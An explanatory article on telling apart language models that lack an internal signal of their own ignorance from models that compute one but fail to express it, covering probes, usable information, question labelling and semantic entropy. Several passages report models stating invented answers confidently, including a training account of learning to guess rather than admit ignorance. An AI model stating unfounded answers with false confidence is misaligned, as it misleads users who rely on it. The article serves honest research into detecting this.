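# Does a language model lack a signal of its own ignorance, or fail to express one? How to tell the two apart

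## The two hypotheses and what each predicts

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. They answer questions well enough that many people use them as reference works. They also make up answers, called hallucinations, with names, dates and quotations that no source contains, in the same assured tone as their correct answers. Readers usually can't tell the two apart without looking them up, so researchers have asked whether the difference can be detected inside the program.

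Suppose a nineteenth-century land surveyor named Henrik Vaalund appears in one parish history and almost nowhere else. Someone asks a model for his birth year, and it answers 1843, which is wrong. Perhaps nothing inside the model distinguished this question from one about Charles Darwin, so it had no signal of its ignorance to express. Or perhaps something inside the model did differ between the two questions, in a way that tracked whether a correct answer was available, but the model's answer did not reflect it.

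An *ignorance signal* is a quantity the model computes that differs between questions it can answer correctly and questions it cannot. For a given class of errors, the *missing-signal hypothesis* is that the model computes no usable ignorance signal, and the *unexpressed-signal hypothesis* is that it computes one but its answer does not reflect it. The remedy depends on which is true. If the signal exists, a developer can get the model to use it when deciding whether to say "I don't know", but a model without one first needs a way to detect gaps in its knowledge or to look things up.

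The model writes the same sentence about Vaalund under both hypotheses, so most of the tests examine the model's internals. Outsiders can run these tests only on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters (the numbers that determine what the model computes). Most of the evidence comes from models with 3 to 35 billion parameters, and it may not apply to the largest closed systems.

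### From question to answer

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. At each position, a layer takes the current vector, draws on the vectors at earlier positions through a step called attention, and adds its result to the current vector. The vector at one layer and one position is called a *hidden state*, or the residual stream at that point.

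After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, called the next-token distribution. The program picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn according to these probabilities (*sampling*), appends it to the text and starts again. If a year were a single token, the distribution for Vaalund might give 0.09 to 1843, 0.08 to 1847 and the rest to dozens of other years, while the distribution for Darwin might give 0.97 to 1809. The printed text would show only one year in each case.

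A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's hidden states. Most probes are linear, meaning that they compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. To build a probe for ignorance, researchers run the model on many questions, save the hidden states, and label each question by whether the model can answer it. They fit the probe to predict these labels from the hidden states, then test it on questions they did not use for fitting.

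The usual measure of a probe is its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores six questions for "cannot answer". The three that the model cannot answer get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three that it can answer get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three scores in the second group, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two. The probe therefore orders seven of the nine pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.78, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A separate check is needed for *calibration*, for example whether the model fails on nine in ten of the questions that score 0.9.

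A probe only reads the hidden state, while steering and patching change it. In *steering*, the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the hidden state during a run and observes how the answer changes. The vector might be the average hidden state on unanswerable questions minus the average on answerable ones. In *patching*, the experimenter copies part of the hidden state from one run into another, say from the Darwin question into the Vaalund question, to find out which parts affect the answer.

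### Why information alone settles nothing

Let *Q* be the text of a question and *K* a label that is 1 if the model can answer it and 0 if not. *H* is the model's hidden state, *M* is its next-token distribution, and *W* is the words it outputs. To measure *K*, one can sample many answers and set *K* to 1 if the share of correct answers is above a cut-off, such as half. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used the share itself as the true value.

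*K* depends on both the question and the particular model, unlike a label for how hard people find a question or whether a statement is true. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) criticise earlier probing work for conflating the two. Their example is the statement that Bissau is in Congo. A map shows that this is false, but the name Bissau may never have appeared in the model's training data, which would leave the model no basis for judging the statement true or false. In 16 open models, they found a signal for such "neither" statements distinct from the signals for true and for false.

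Mutual information between *H* and *K* does not work as a definition of an ignorance signal. It measures how much the hidden state reduces uncertainty about whether the model can answer. Once the model and the correct answers are fixed, the question determines *K*. If the hidden state determines the question, it also determines *K*, and the mutual information is as large as it can be whatever the model does with the question.

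The hidden state almost always determines the question. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that for standard models, with smooth components and ordinary random starting values, two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token with probability one. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same hidden state. Deliberate choices such as quantisation, which rounds the model's numbers, can break the guarantee. The theorem also covers untrained networks, so the hidden states of a network with random parameters hold, in principle, full information about which questions a trained model can answer, even though the random network has not computed an ignorance signal.

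Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) had run into the same problem with grammar in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Assuming that no two sentences share a representation, they showed that the vectors inside a language model contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore teach us only about language, not about the model. They concluded that researchers should consider how easily the information can be extracted, but left it to others to define ease of extraction.

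### Information that a limited reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information and illustrates it with an intercepted message in cipher. The message contains the enemy's plans in full, and a reader with unlimited computing power could recover them, but it is useless to everyone else until somebody decrypts it. Decryption adds no information in the classical sense, but it makes the plans usable.

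To make this exact, fix a family *V* of permitted readers, for instance all linear probes. Each reader takes an input *X* and returns a probability for each value of *K*; the family must also contain readers that ignore the input. A reader that gives probability *p* to the value that turns out true incurs a loss of −log₂ *p* bits. Write *L<sub>V</sub>*(*K* | *X*) for the smallest average loss that any reader in the family can reach with *X* in view, and *L<sub>V</sub>*(*K*) for the smallest without it. The usable information, which Xu and colleagues call predictive *V*-information, is the difference:

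*I<sub>V</sub>*(*X* → *K*) = *L<sub>V</sub>*(*K*) − *L<sub>V</sub>*(*K* | *X*)

Suppose the model can answer half of a set of questions. A predictor with no input does best by assigning probability 0.5 to each label, "can answer" and "can't answer", for a loss of 1 bit per question. If the best linear probe of the hidden state assigns probability 0.8 to the correct label every time, its loss is 0.32 bits per question. The usable information is the difference, 0.68 bits.

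A claim that a signal is missing is definite only if it specifies which readers are allowed. With no limit on the readers, usable information equals mutual information, and the missing-signal hypothesis is false of every model, including the random network. The hypothesis is true of every model if readers can only make a constant guess, because usable information is then zero. Unlike mutual information, usable information can also grow as the model processes the question, so "the model computes a signal" can mean precisely that this growth occurs.

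Some of the 0.68 bits may owe nothing to that processing. The wording alone suggests that a question about a parish surveyor is harder than one about Darwin. *Conditional probing* (2021) handles this by measuring usable information beyond a baseline *B*:

*I<sub>V</sub>*(*H* → *K* | *B*) = *L<sub>V</sub>*(*K* | *B*) − *L<sub>V</sub>*(*K* | *B*, *H*)

If a classifier that uses only simple text features always assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct label, its loss is 0.74 bits. If adding the hidden state as an input raises that probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.32 bits. Only the difference, about 0.4 bits, counts as evidence of a signal that the model has computed.

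For a stated class of questions, a stated family *V* and a stated baseline *B*, the two hypotheses then read as follows.

- Missing signal: *I<sub>V</sub>*(*H* → *K* | *B*) is close to zero at every layer and position.
- Unexpressed signal: *I<sub>V</sub>*(*H* → *K* | *B*) is clearly above zero at some layer and position, and the words *W* give much less usable information about *K* to a reader who does not already know the answer.

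The last condition matters because a reader who knows when Vaalund was born can tell from "1843" alone that the model got it wrong. Each hypothesis is about a class of errors, so the first can be true of a model's invented birth years and the second true of the same model's arithmetic errors.

The two hypotheses also differ in how they can be established. A single successful probe, compared against a fair baseline, refutes the missing-signal hypothesis for that family of probes. A failed probe is much weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because it may have used the wrong layer or too few examples. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a probe score of 0.5 can mean either that the model is undecided or that the probe is weak.

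In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave an early, optimistic answer in "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know". They had models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters propose an answer and then state the probability that it was true. They also trained models, through an added output, to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly, and called this predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". The predictions were good on the kind of question used in training. Models trained on trivia could still distinguish, to a significant degree, the questions they would get right from those they would get wrong in arithmetic, code and story completion, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated.

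The same paper raises the baseline problem: P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is in general and reveal little about the particular model. As a partial check, the researchers took two models of roughly equal ability with different training data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. Swapping the two models' training labels had a small effect. This is some evidence for a signal specific to the model, but the models are now four years old, and because P(IK) required extra training, the result cannot show that the signal existed in the same form before that training.

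### When a signal counts as a representation

A system can receive a usable signal without using it. In an example from an appendix to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), two systems receive the same signal, which carries one full bit of usable information about a yes-or-no outcome. One system makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time, because usable information measures how well the best predictor in a family could use the signal, regardless of how well a particular system does. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction between forming a representation in the hidden state from the input and using it to produce the output, and a probe gives evidence only about whether the representation has formed.

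In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Jacqueline Harding (2023) turned ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science into testable criteria. She splits the model at a chosen hidden state into an upstream part, which produces the state, and a downstream part, which turns it into an output. By her criteria, a pattern of hidden states represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and a hidden state could in principle misrepresent the property.

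The test for information is whether a probe succeeds on new inputs. To test for use, Harding asks for an intervention that makes the property harder to read from the hidden state and leaves other properties unchanged. If the model relies on the information, its output should get worse in the expected way. Her example is a model choosing the verb after "the man with the children". Removing the information about singular and plural should change a near-certain "is" to an even split between "is" and "are". A switch to "was" would not be evidence that the model uses this information, because it changes the tense. By analogy, removing an ignorance signal should make a model that declines to answer about Vaalund start naming years. If it produces gibberish, the intervention has damaged something else.

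To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter changes the hidden state towards the true label and checks whether the model's output improves. Suppose the state on the Vaalund question encodes "can answer". If changing it to "cannot answer" makes the model decline, then the model has an ignorance signal that was wrong on this question.

Applied strictly, the tests require an intervention to work against every way the downstream part might read the property, and no one can list them all. Harding proposes training several probes, preferably small and linear, to stand in for these possible readings. She offers the criteria as building blocks rather than strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

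Two later works disagree with parts of this. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a task, which makes the account less general because the same hidden state may represent a property for one task and not for another. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation by themselves explain neither success nor failure. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which requires beliefs to meet standards of accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity, considers misrepresentation redundant for its purposes.

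Tying the signal to a task seems useful when studying ignorance, because a model may ignore its signal when it answers a plain question but use it when someone asks "Is that answer correct?" Unless a test specifies the task, its result for one case will appear to cover both. Allowing for misrepresentation is also useful, because otherwise a signal that is wrong on one question is easy to confuse with a missing signal.

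### Six routes to the same wrong answer

The model may print "1843" because it has no signal of its own ignorance. In that case, no permitted reader can use the hidden states to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones any better than the wording alone allows. Or the model may have a signal of something else, such as familiarity with a name, which accompanies knowledge often enough to make a probe look successful on a mixed set of questions. The probe fails on questions where familiarity and knowledge don't match, and for those questions the missing-signal hypothesis is right even if the overall score was high.

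A genuine signal can also be present in the hidden state without any later computation depending on it. Such a signal carries information but fails Harding's test of use. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes something close to this, an internal assessment of reliability that has no effect until the model writes a remark such as "Wait, is that correct?". The paper goes too far in claiming that an unwritten assessment cannot affect later text, on the grounds that generation depends only on the tokens already written. When the model computes a new token, attention draws on the hidden states at earlier positions, so an unwritten assessment could have an effect, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

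If a later component does read the signal, other components may still push harder towards naming a year, and the signal is outweighed.

The signal of ignorance may be present in the model's output probabilities but missing from its text, because a year with probability 0.09 looks the same in print as one with 0.97. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the usual way of delivering a model, which passes on only the final text. The paper also cautions that doubt doesn't always spread the probabilities out. It reports that fabricated answers often come with a concentrated distribution, while correct recall of less common facts can come with a flatter one.

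Finally, the model may have a signal of its ignorance that can affect what it writes, but follow a policy of guessing by default. Training could well produce this default. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) attributes phrases like "I'm not sure about this" to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that uses people's judgements of answers, rather than to learning to predict text. If those people prefer a confidently stated year to an admission of ignorance, the model learns to give a year.

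The table shows what each case predicts when it holds alone. More than one case can hold in a real model, and the last three combine easily. "Baseline" is how well a comparable probe does using the wording of the question.

| Case | Answers alone | Probe on hidden states | Inside compared with output | Changing the signal | Tracing the path | Training to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | Confidence is no guide to correctness beyond the baseline | At baseline | No gap | No change makes the model decline on the right questions only | Nothing to follow | Model learns to decline by topic or wording; little carries over |
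| Signal of something else, e.g. familiarity | Confident errors about familiar names | Good on mixed questions, at baseline once familiarity is held equal | Apparent gap, which closes once familiarity is held equal | Shifts declining by familiarity, whatever the model can answer | Path starts at recognition of the name | Declines on unfamiliar names, still errs on familiar ones |
| Signal that nothing reads | Same as no signal | Above baseline at some layer | Wide gap | Removing it changes nothing | Signal is present, later parts do not respond | Carries over to new topics if training connects the signal |
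| Signal read but outweighed | Faint traces of doubt | Above baseline | Part of the signal gets through | Strengthening it produces "I don't know" | Opposing pushes, with the one towards an answer larger | Small changes suffice and carry over |
| Signal reaches probabilities, not words | Probabilities and repeated samples show doubt, a single answer does not | Above baseline up to the last layer | Gap lies between *M* and *W* | Moves the probabilities, often not the top word | Signal survives to the last layer | Model learns to put its probabilities into words |
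| Policy of guessing | Doubt appears when the prompt invites it or penalises errors | Above baseline | Gap shrinks when the prompt changes | Works best on the choice between answering and declining | Signal arrives, but the bar for declining is high | Rewarding "I don't know" shifts the bar quickly |

A model with no signal of its own ignorance and a model that has the signal but doesn't use it can't be told apart by their answers alone, so separating them requires a probe. If the probe finds a signal, an intervention is still needed to determine whether the model doesn't use it or whether other influences on the answer outweigh it.

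The column that compares hidden states with output is the easiest to over-read, because a gap between them can have causes other than an unexpressed signal. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which hidden states hold information that the generated text does not reflect. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such gaps case by case in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using questions about whether an answer or statement was correct. On one set of factual claims, GPT-J's outputs were right 50.4% of the time and a linear probe 71.0%. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the figures were 61.8% and 62.5%. Most disagreements arose where either the probe or the output was unsure. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common only on the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. The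 probe also had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its outputs became more accurate than the probe, by 4.0 percentage points on the factual claims and 6.9 on science questions.

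## Choosing questions the model does not know

Most of the tests start with two sets of questions, ones the model can answer and ones it can't, and the choice of questions for the second set can determine the result. Suppose researchers use questions about next week's lottery numbers. A probe will easily separate these from questions about Darwin, but perhaps only because they concern the future. The researchers might then report a signal of ignorance without having shown that the model has one when asked about Henrik Vaalund.

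### Four kinds of question

Some questions are unanswerable, such as what Shakespeare ate on his tenth birthday. Every model fails on them, and their wording often makes it clear that they can't be answered. If a probe can pick them out, the model distinguishes this type of question, but that is weak evidence that it tracks gaps in its own knowledge.

Questions about invented entities also have no right answer, but their wording can be ordinary apart from the name. A model can at most detect that the name matches nothing it has learned.

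Other questions, such as the year of Vaalund's birth, have a recorded answer that the model never learned. These questions fit the missing-signal hypothesis most closely, but they are the hardest to collect. Outsiders rarely know what the training data contained, and a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact was absent from it.

A model may also answer a question wrongly even though it answers correctly under another prompt or on another sample. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked the open model Llama-3.1-8B for the national animal of Greenland. It answered "polar bear", which their answer key counts as correct. When the prompt began with a request for truthful and accurate responses, it answered "Arctic fox". If researchers label this question as one the model can't answer, they will penalise a probe for correctly detecting that the model has the fact.

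Researchers should decide which kinds of question they are studying before they see any answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) registers in advance what information is available to the model for each category of question. One category asks for a value missing from a supplied document, so stored knowledge cannot help.

### Knowable and unknowable uncertainty

A model can be unsure of the next word because it lacks a fact or because many words would fit. Only one continuation is right after "Vänern is the largest lake in", so uncertainty there reflects ignorance, but dozens are fine after "Vänern is". Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in ordinary text, using models that are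 now several generations old.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word, so these researchers at Harvard used a larger model as a stand-in. They ran a small model, such as LLaMA 7B, and a large one, such as LLaMA 65B, on the same passages and computed the entropy of each next-token distribution. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 0 bits if one token has all the probability and 1 bit if two tokens have half each. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic where the large model was nearly certain, with entropy below about 0.2, and aleatoric where the large model was about as unsure as the small one. They then trained probes on the small model's hidden states to predict the label.

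The two models tend to be uncertain in the same places, so a probe could score well using only the small model's entropy. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues trained separate probes on narrow bands of that entropy, such as 2 to 3. They also balanced the preceding token across the two labels, because both models are usually uncertain after a full stop. The probes still reached an AUROC above 0.9 on new Wikipedia articles, and above 0.8 on computer code without further training.

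Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method without labels. It puts a candidate answer into the prompt ("Vänern is the largest lake in Norway"), repeats the unfinished sentence and checks whether the model copies the candidate. They reasoned that a model should copy more readily when it lacks a fact than when many words would fit. The method gave an AUROC of about 0.70 on LLaMA models, against 0.55 for simple entropy, but it failed on Pythia models, which they describe as prone to repeating text in any case.

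The probe results are good evidence that small models carry information about which of their uncertain predictions a larger model would resolve. However, the labels don't exactly match what the small model can't answer, because a fact that neither model has learned counts as unknowable. The researchers acknowledge that the larger model's ignorance adds errors to the labels. The experiment also covered only tokens where the small model's output was already visibly uncertain, so it did not test confident errors.

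### A labelling procedure

Researchers can label questions with short factual answers as known or unknown by testing the model on them. The steps below combine practices from several recent studies.

1. Choose questions with a single, stable answer that a grader can check. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, put each candidate question to a model with web search and discarded the fact if several answers came back.
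2. Write several phrasings of each question that add no hints. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, found that labels settle at about ten paraphrases, where they agree well with the labels from a full pool of 30.
3. Sample several answers to each phrasing, at a fixed temperature. Temperature is the setting that controls how often the program picks less probable tokens.
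4. Grade every answer as correct, wrong, declined or impossible to grade. A refusal isn't an invented answer, so it needs its own label.
5. Set two thresholds on the share of correct answers, one for "can't answer" and one for "can answer", and drop the questions in between.
6. Repeat the later tests with the thresholds moved, and report both results.

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions ten times each, with two samples for each of five phrasings. It gets no answers right on 300 questions, one or two right on 100, three to five on 80, six or seven on 70, eight or nine on 130, and all ten on 320.

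| Rule | "Can't answer" | Dropped | "Can answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 right against 10 right | 300 | 380 | 320 |
| At most 2 against at least 8 | 400 | 150 | 450 |
| At most 5 against at least 6 | 480 | 0 | 520 |

If the model answers a question correctly two times out of ten, the strictest rule drops the question, while the others count it as "can't answer". The strictest rule gives the cleanest labels, but it also makes the probe's task easier by removing every question the model gets right only some of the time. A high AUROC on the remaining 620 questions is therefore little evidence of how well the probe would do on the other 380.

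Even the strictest rule misclassifies some questions. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try, it has a 35% chance of missing all ten (0.9 to the tenth power). So the 300 questions the model never answered correctly probably include some that it can occasionally answer. A model can also get every try right without knowing the answer. On yes-or-no questions, a model that always says "yes" scores ten out of ten whenever the correct answer is yes.

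Pooling the ten answers also hides which phrasings produced the right ones. Suppose the model answers a question correctly in both samples under two phrasings and in neither sample under the other three. The second rule in the table drops this question because four right answers fall in its middle range. The model counts as knowing the answer if one successful phrasing is enough, but not if all five must succeed.

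The choice of standard matters a great deal for large models. Calderon and colleagues tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight answers per question and a threshold of one half. They counted a fact as stored if the model could produce it in at least one of two tasks that supplied the original text leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this standard. They counted a fact as known only if the model passed all four ordinary questions about it, two of which asked for the relation in reverse. When the same models answered without first reasoning in writing, they failed this stricter standard on 25–33% of the facts. The stricter standard therefore leaves hundreds of missing facts to study, while the lenient one leaves almost none, at least among facts from Wikipedia.

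Kim and colleagues used a lenient rule on two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. With ten variants per question, the models gave the right answer to at least one variant for 62% of the questions they had first got wrong. For 36%, they answered no variant correctly and never expressed doubt. Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" cut this last group to 4%, because admitting uncertainty on any one variant was enough to remove a question from the group.

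Further variants can only move questions out of the "never right" group, so its size is an upper bound on how many questions the model can't answer under any variant. But the 62% may be too high. For the median question in that group, Gemma was right under only 17% of a pool of 30 variants, and Llama under 13%. Some of these successes could be lucky guesses, since a model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly will be right at least once in ten independent tries 40% of the time.

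### Errors made despite knowledge

HACK ("Hallucinations along Certainty and Knowledge axes") sorts errors by whether the model has the fact and how certain its wrong answer is. In an earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi and colleagues studied whether a model that has the fact can still be highly certain of a wrong answer. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on two standard sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

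The researchers first collected six answers per question, one by always taking the most probable token and five by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The prompt showed three worked examples. On TriviaQA, the models got all six answers right for 65–67% of the questions and none right for 29–32%. On Natural Questions, the figures were 31–35% and 60–64%. The researchers dropped the 3–5% of questions for which the models got some answers right but not all.

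The middle group is small partly because all six answers came from the same prompt and were sampled at a low temperature, which tends to repeat the most probable answer. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that rephrasing would produce a right answer to many of the questions that got none in six tries. HACK counts every question with no right answers as one the model does not know, although the paper acknowledges that a model may store a fact and still consistently fail to produce it.

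The researchers then took the questions with six right answers and changed the text before them. Some versions included a request for accuracy, some were written in the voice of a nervous or folksy speaker, and others looked like everyday requests for help. One described a struggling student and contained deliberate typing errors. The models now answered 4–6% of the TriviaQA questions wrongly, and 7–14% of those from Natural Questions. The error rate was about the same with requests for accuracy as with the other versions. The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, which may have caused some of the errors.

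Simhi and colleagues assessed how certain the wrong answers were using the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the runner-up, and *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely the meanings of repeated answers vary. They set each cut-off to minimise the number of certain errors plus uncertain correct answers, which works against finding certain errors. They measured certainty only where the model had the knowledge, so they give no figures for the half of the scheme where it did not.

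| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the knowledge | 9–43% of these errors | 57–91% of these errors |
| Model lacks the knowledge | Not measured | Not measured |

The ranges cover different models, question sets and measures of certainty. The errors in the upper row are a small part of all errors. On TriviaQA, everyday prompts led Mistral to make errors on about 765 of the questions it had previously answered correctly six times. It had given no right answers to another 7,650 questions. If it also got those 7,650 wrong under the everyday prompts, errors despite knowledge made up about one in eleven of all these errors.

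To check the sorting, the researchers steered the models' hidden states towards those of correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer and 5–7% of the other errors. The difference supports the sorting, because steering adds no facts. But most errors in both groups remained, so failing to correct a particular answer this way is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

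The certain errors also recurred across prompts more than chance would predict, so they are probably not just noise around the cut-off. For Mistral on Natural Questions, with certainty read from the first token, the sets of certain errors under two prompts overlapped by 41% on average, against 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. (The overlap is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either.) Different models made mostly different errors, which overlapped by only 9–16% on questions that both models knew. Researchers therefore can't use one model's errors to label questions for another.

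### Other differences between the two piles

Even with careful labeling, the questions a model can answer differ from those it can't in ways that a probe can detect, and the hardest difference to remove is the popularity of the entity. Calderon and colleagues found that the largest models had stored rare facts nearly as often as popular ones but recalled them less often, frequently by more than 25 percentage points. The questions a model can't answer will therefore tend to involve more obscure people and places. Researchers can roughly control for this by comparing questions about entities whose Wikipedia pages get similar numbers of visits.

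A probe can also predict the label from the style of the question. In HACK's data for Llama, TriviaQA supplied 69% of the 22,867 questions the model answered correctly six times and 33% of the 22,095 it never answered correctly. If someone pooled TriviaQA with the other dataset, a probe that recognised only which dataset a question came from would reach an AUROC of 0.68. Simhi and colleagues avoided this by reporting the datasets separately. Within a dataset, researchers still need to balance the kind of answer requested, because a model may be better at naming countries than at giving dates.

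Longer answers have more chances to go wrong. If each token has a 90% chance of being right, a one-token answer is right 90% of the time and a five-token answer 59%. A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the answer can therefore predict errors partly from length. HACK kept only questions whose correct answers had at most five tokens. This narrows the range of lengths but doesn't make them equal in the two groups, so it is safer to match the lengths or to read the hidden state before the answer begins.

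Grading mistakes distort results most when the model makes few real errors. If a model knows the answers to 1,000 questions but gets 50 wrong under a new prompt, a grader that rejects 1% of the 950 correct answers because of a synonym or a spelling adds about ten false errors. About one in six of the apparent errors is then a correct answer. Simhi and colleagues checked 40 supposed errors by hand and found that one was correct. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. For the part of the study on certainty, they added filters for synonyms and near matches, which removed 10–45% of the apparent errors. Existing benchmarks for detecting hallucinations have their own artefacts, which require separate checks on the answers.

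### Odd names and matched pairs

A model can't know anything about invented entities, but a probe may detect them by their unusual names. Suppose a researcher makes up 100 people with names like Trelvok Ashmund, pairs each with a famous person, and finds that a probe ranks the invented person as less known in 95 of the pairs. A program that uses only the spelling of the names could do about as well. Unusual names break into unusual tokens, and the hidden states near those tokens will reflect this whether or not the model computes anything about its own knowledge.

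In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used mostly real names rather than made-up ones, taking players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about each entity, and counted it as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest. They found some components of the hidden state that were active almost only on known entities, and others that were active almost only on unknown ones.

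Some of Ferrando and colleagues' illustrations use altered names, which vary in how well they guard against the spelling problem. "Michael Joordan" differs from "Michael Jordan" by one letter, so a detector of odd names would pick up the misspelling. "Turquoise Submarine" is a better counterpart to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" because both consist of ordinary words. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the titles of 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" components were active more often on these titles and the "known" components less often. People choose real titles in much the same way before and after a cut-off date, so strangeness is a less likely explanation for this result. The result still can't separate a signal that the model lacks a particular fact from a signal that a name is unfamiliar. A related approach produces a different kind of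 label by blocking the model's attention to the name to see whether the answer depends on the name.

A stricter design pairs two questions about the same person, one that the model can answer and one that it can't. The model might get one footballer's birthplace right but not their first club, and another's first club right but not their birthplace. If each type of question appears equally often among the answerable and unanswerable questions, neither the name nor the question type alone can predict whether the model can answer. A probe that detects only odd names, or only fame, will then rank about 50 of 100 pairs correctly. A higher score has to depend on the particular combination of person and question, as a signal about a missing fact would.

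## What the model's answers alone can show

Outsiders can't read the hidden states of closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, but they can ask a question many times, reword it, ask about the facts behind it, or tell the model that a wrong answer will lose points.

Tests that use only a model's answers can refute the hypothesis that it lacks a signal of its own ignorance, but they can't confirm it. If the answers to many questions vary in a way that tracks which ones are right, and the wording of the questions doesn't explain the pattern, then such a signal has reached the output. If there is no such pattern, the model may lack the signal or may have it and fail to express it.

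### Asking for the supporting facts separately

A model can answer wrongly because it lacks a fact or because it fails to use one it has. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, separated these causes with Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. For each pair, Gemini wrote a short biography that fitted both people, then added a fact that ruled one out. The model under test received the biography and both names, and had to choose which scientist it described.

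In an example from the paper, the biography describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. It may still pick Einstein because his name appears so often with special relativity in its training data.

Hu and colleagues also asked two supporting questions for each item, separately and without web search. One tested the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist, and the other tested whether the right scientist fitted the description. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low-thinking setting, answered both correctly for 76.34% of the items. It still chose the wrong scientist on 18.99% of those items, which made up 61% of all its errors.

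Complete ignorance, meaning that the model got both supporting questions wrong, accounted for only 1.29% of this Claude setting's errors. The highest share across the eight settings tested was 5.50%, for the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2. This measure leaves out partial ignorance, where the model got exactly one supporting question wrong, which accounted for about 38% of Claude's errors. It also misses cases where the model guessed correctly. If a model knows neither fact but can guess each answer with even odds, it will get both wrong only a quarter of the time, so a measured 5.5% could mean a true share of about 22%.

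The other results are consistent with a failure to use knowledge. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, Claude's error rate fell from 23.90% to 0.17%, and there were no errors in six of the eight settings. More thinking cut Claude's error rate to 6.22% without any new facts, but made little difference to GPT-5.2. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions in which the prompt states the deciding fact. One of the paper's examples asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Models that answer "walk" seem to associate short distances with walking and overlook that the car has to be there. The four models tested on the 500 questions got between 3.6% and 36.4% of them wrong.

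Correct answers to the supporting questions suggest that an error came from a failure to use knowledge rather than from ignorance, but they don't count against either hypothesis about the signal. A model can have the relevant facts about Fermi and Einstein, choose Einstein, and compute nothing that marks the choice as unreliable, in which case it has the knowledge but lacks the signal. Another model might not know Vaalund's birth year and have a clear internal signal that it doesn't.

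### Asking again

A model that guesses will often guess differently the next time. *Semantic entropy* measures this by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing how widely the answers spread over the groups. If a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the answers falls into group *i*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log₂ *p<sub>i</sub>*

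Suppose we ask a model for Henrik Vaalund's birth year ten times, and it gives 1843 four times, 1847 three times, 1851 twice and 1839 once. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.53 + 0.52 + 0.46 + 0.33 = 1.85 bits. When we ask about Darwin, it gives 1809 every time, so the entropy is 0 bits.

The grouping matters because the same answer can be worded in several ways. If the ten Darwin answers came in five phrasings, twice each, counting each phrasing as a separate answer would give 2.32 bits and make Darwin's birth year look more doubtful than Vaalund's. Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known version of the method in 2024, and it is still a standard baseline for newer detectors.

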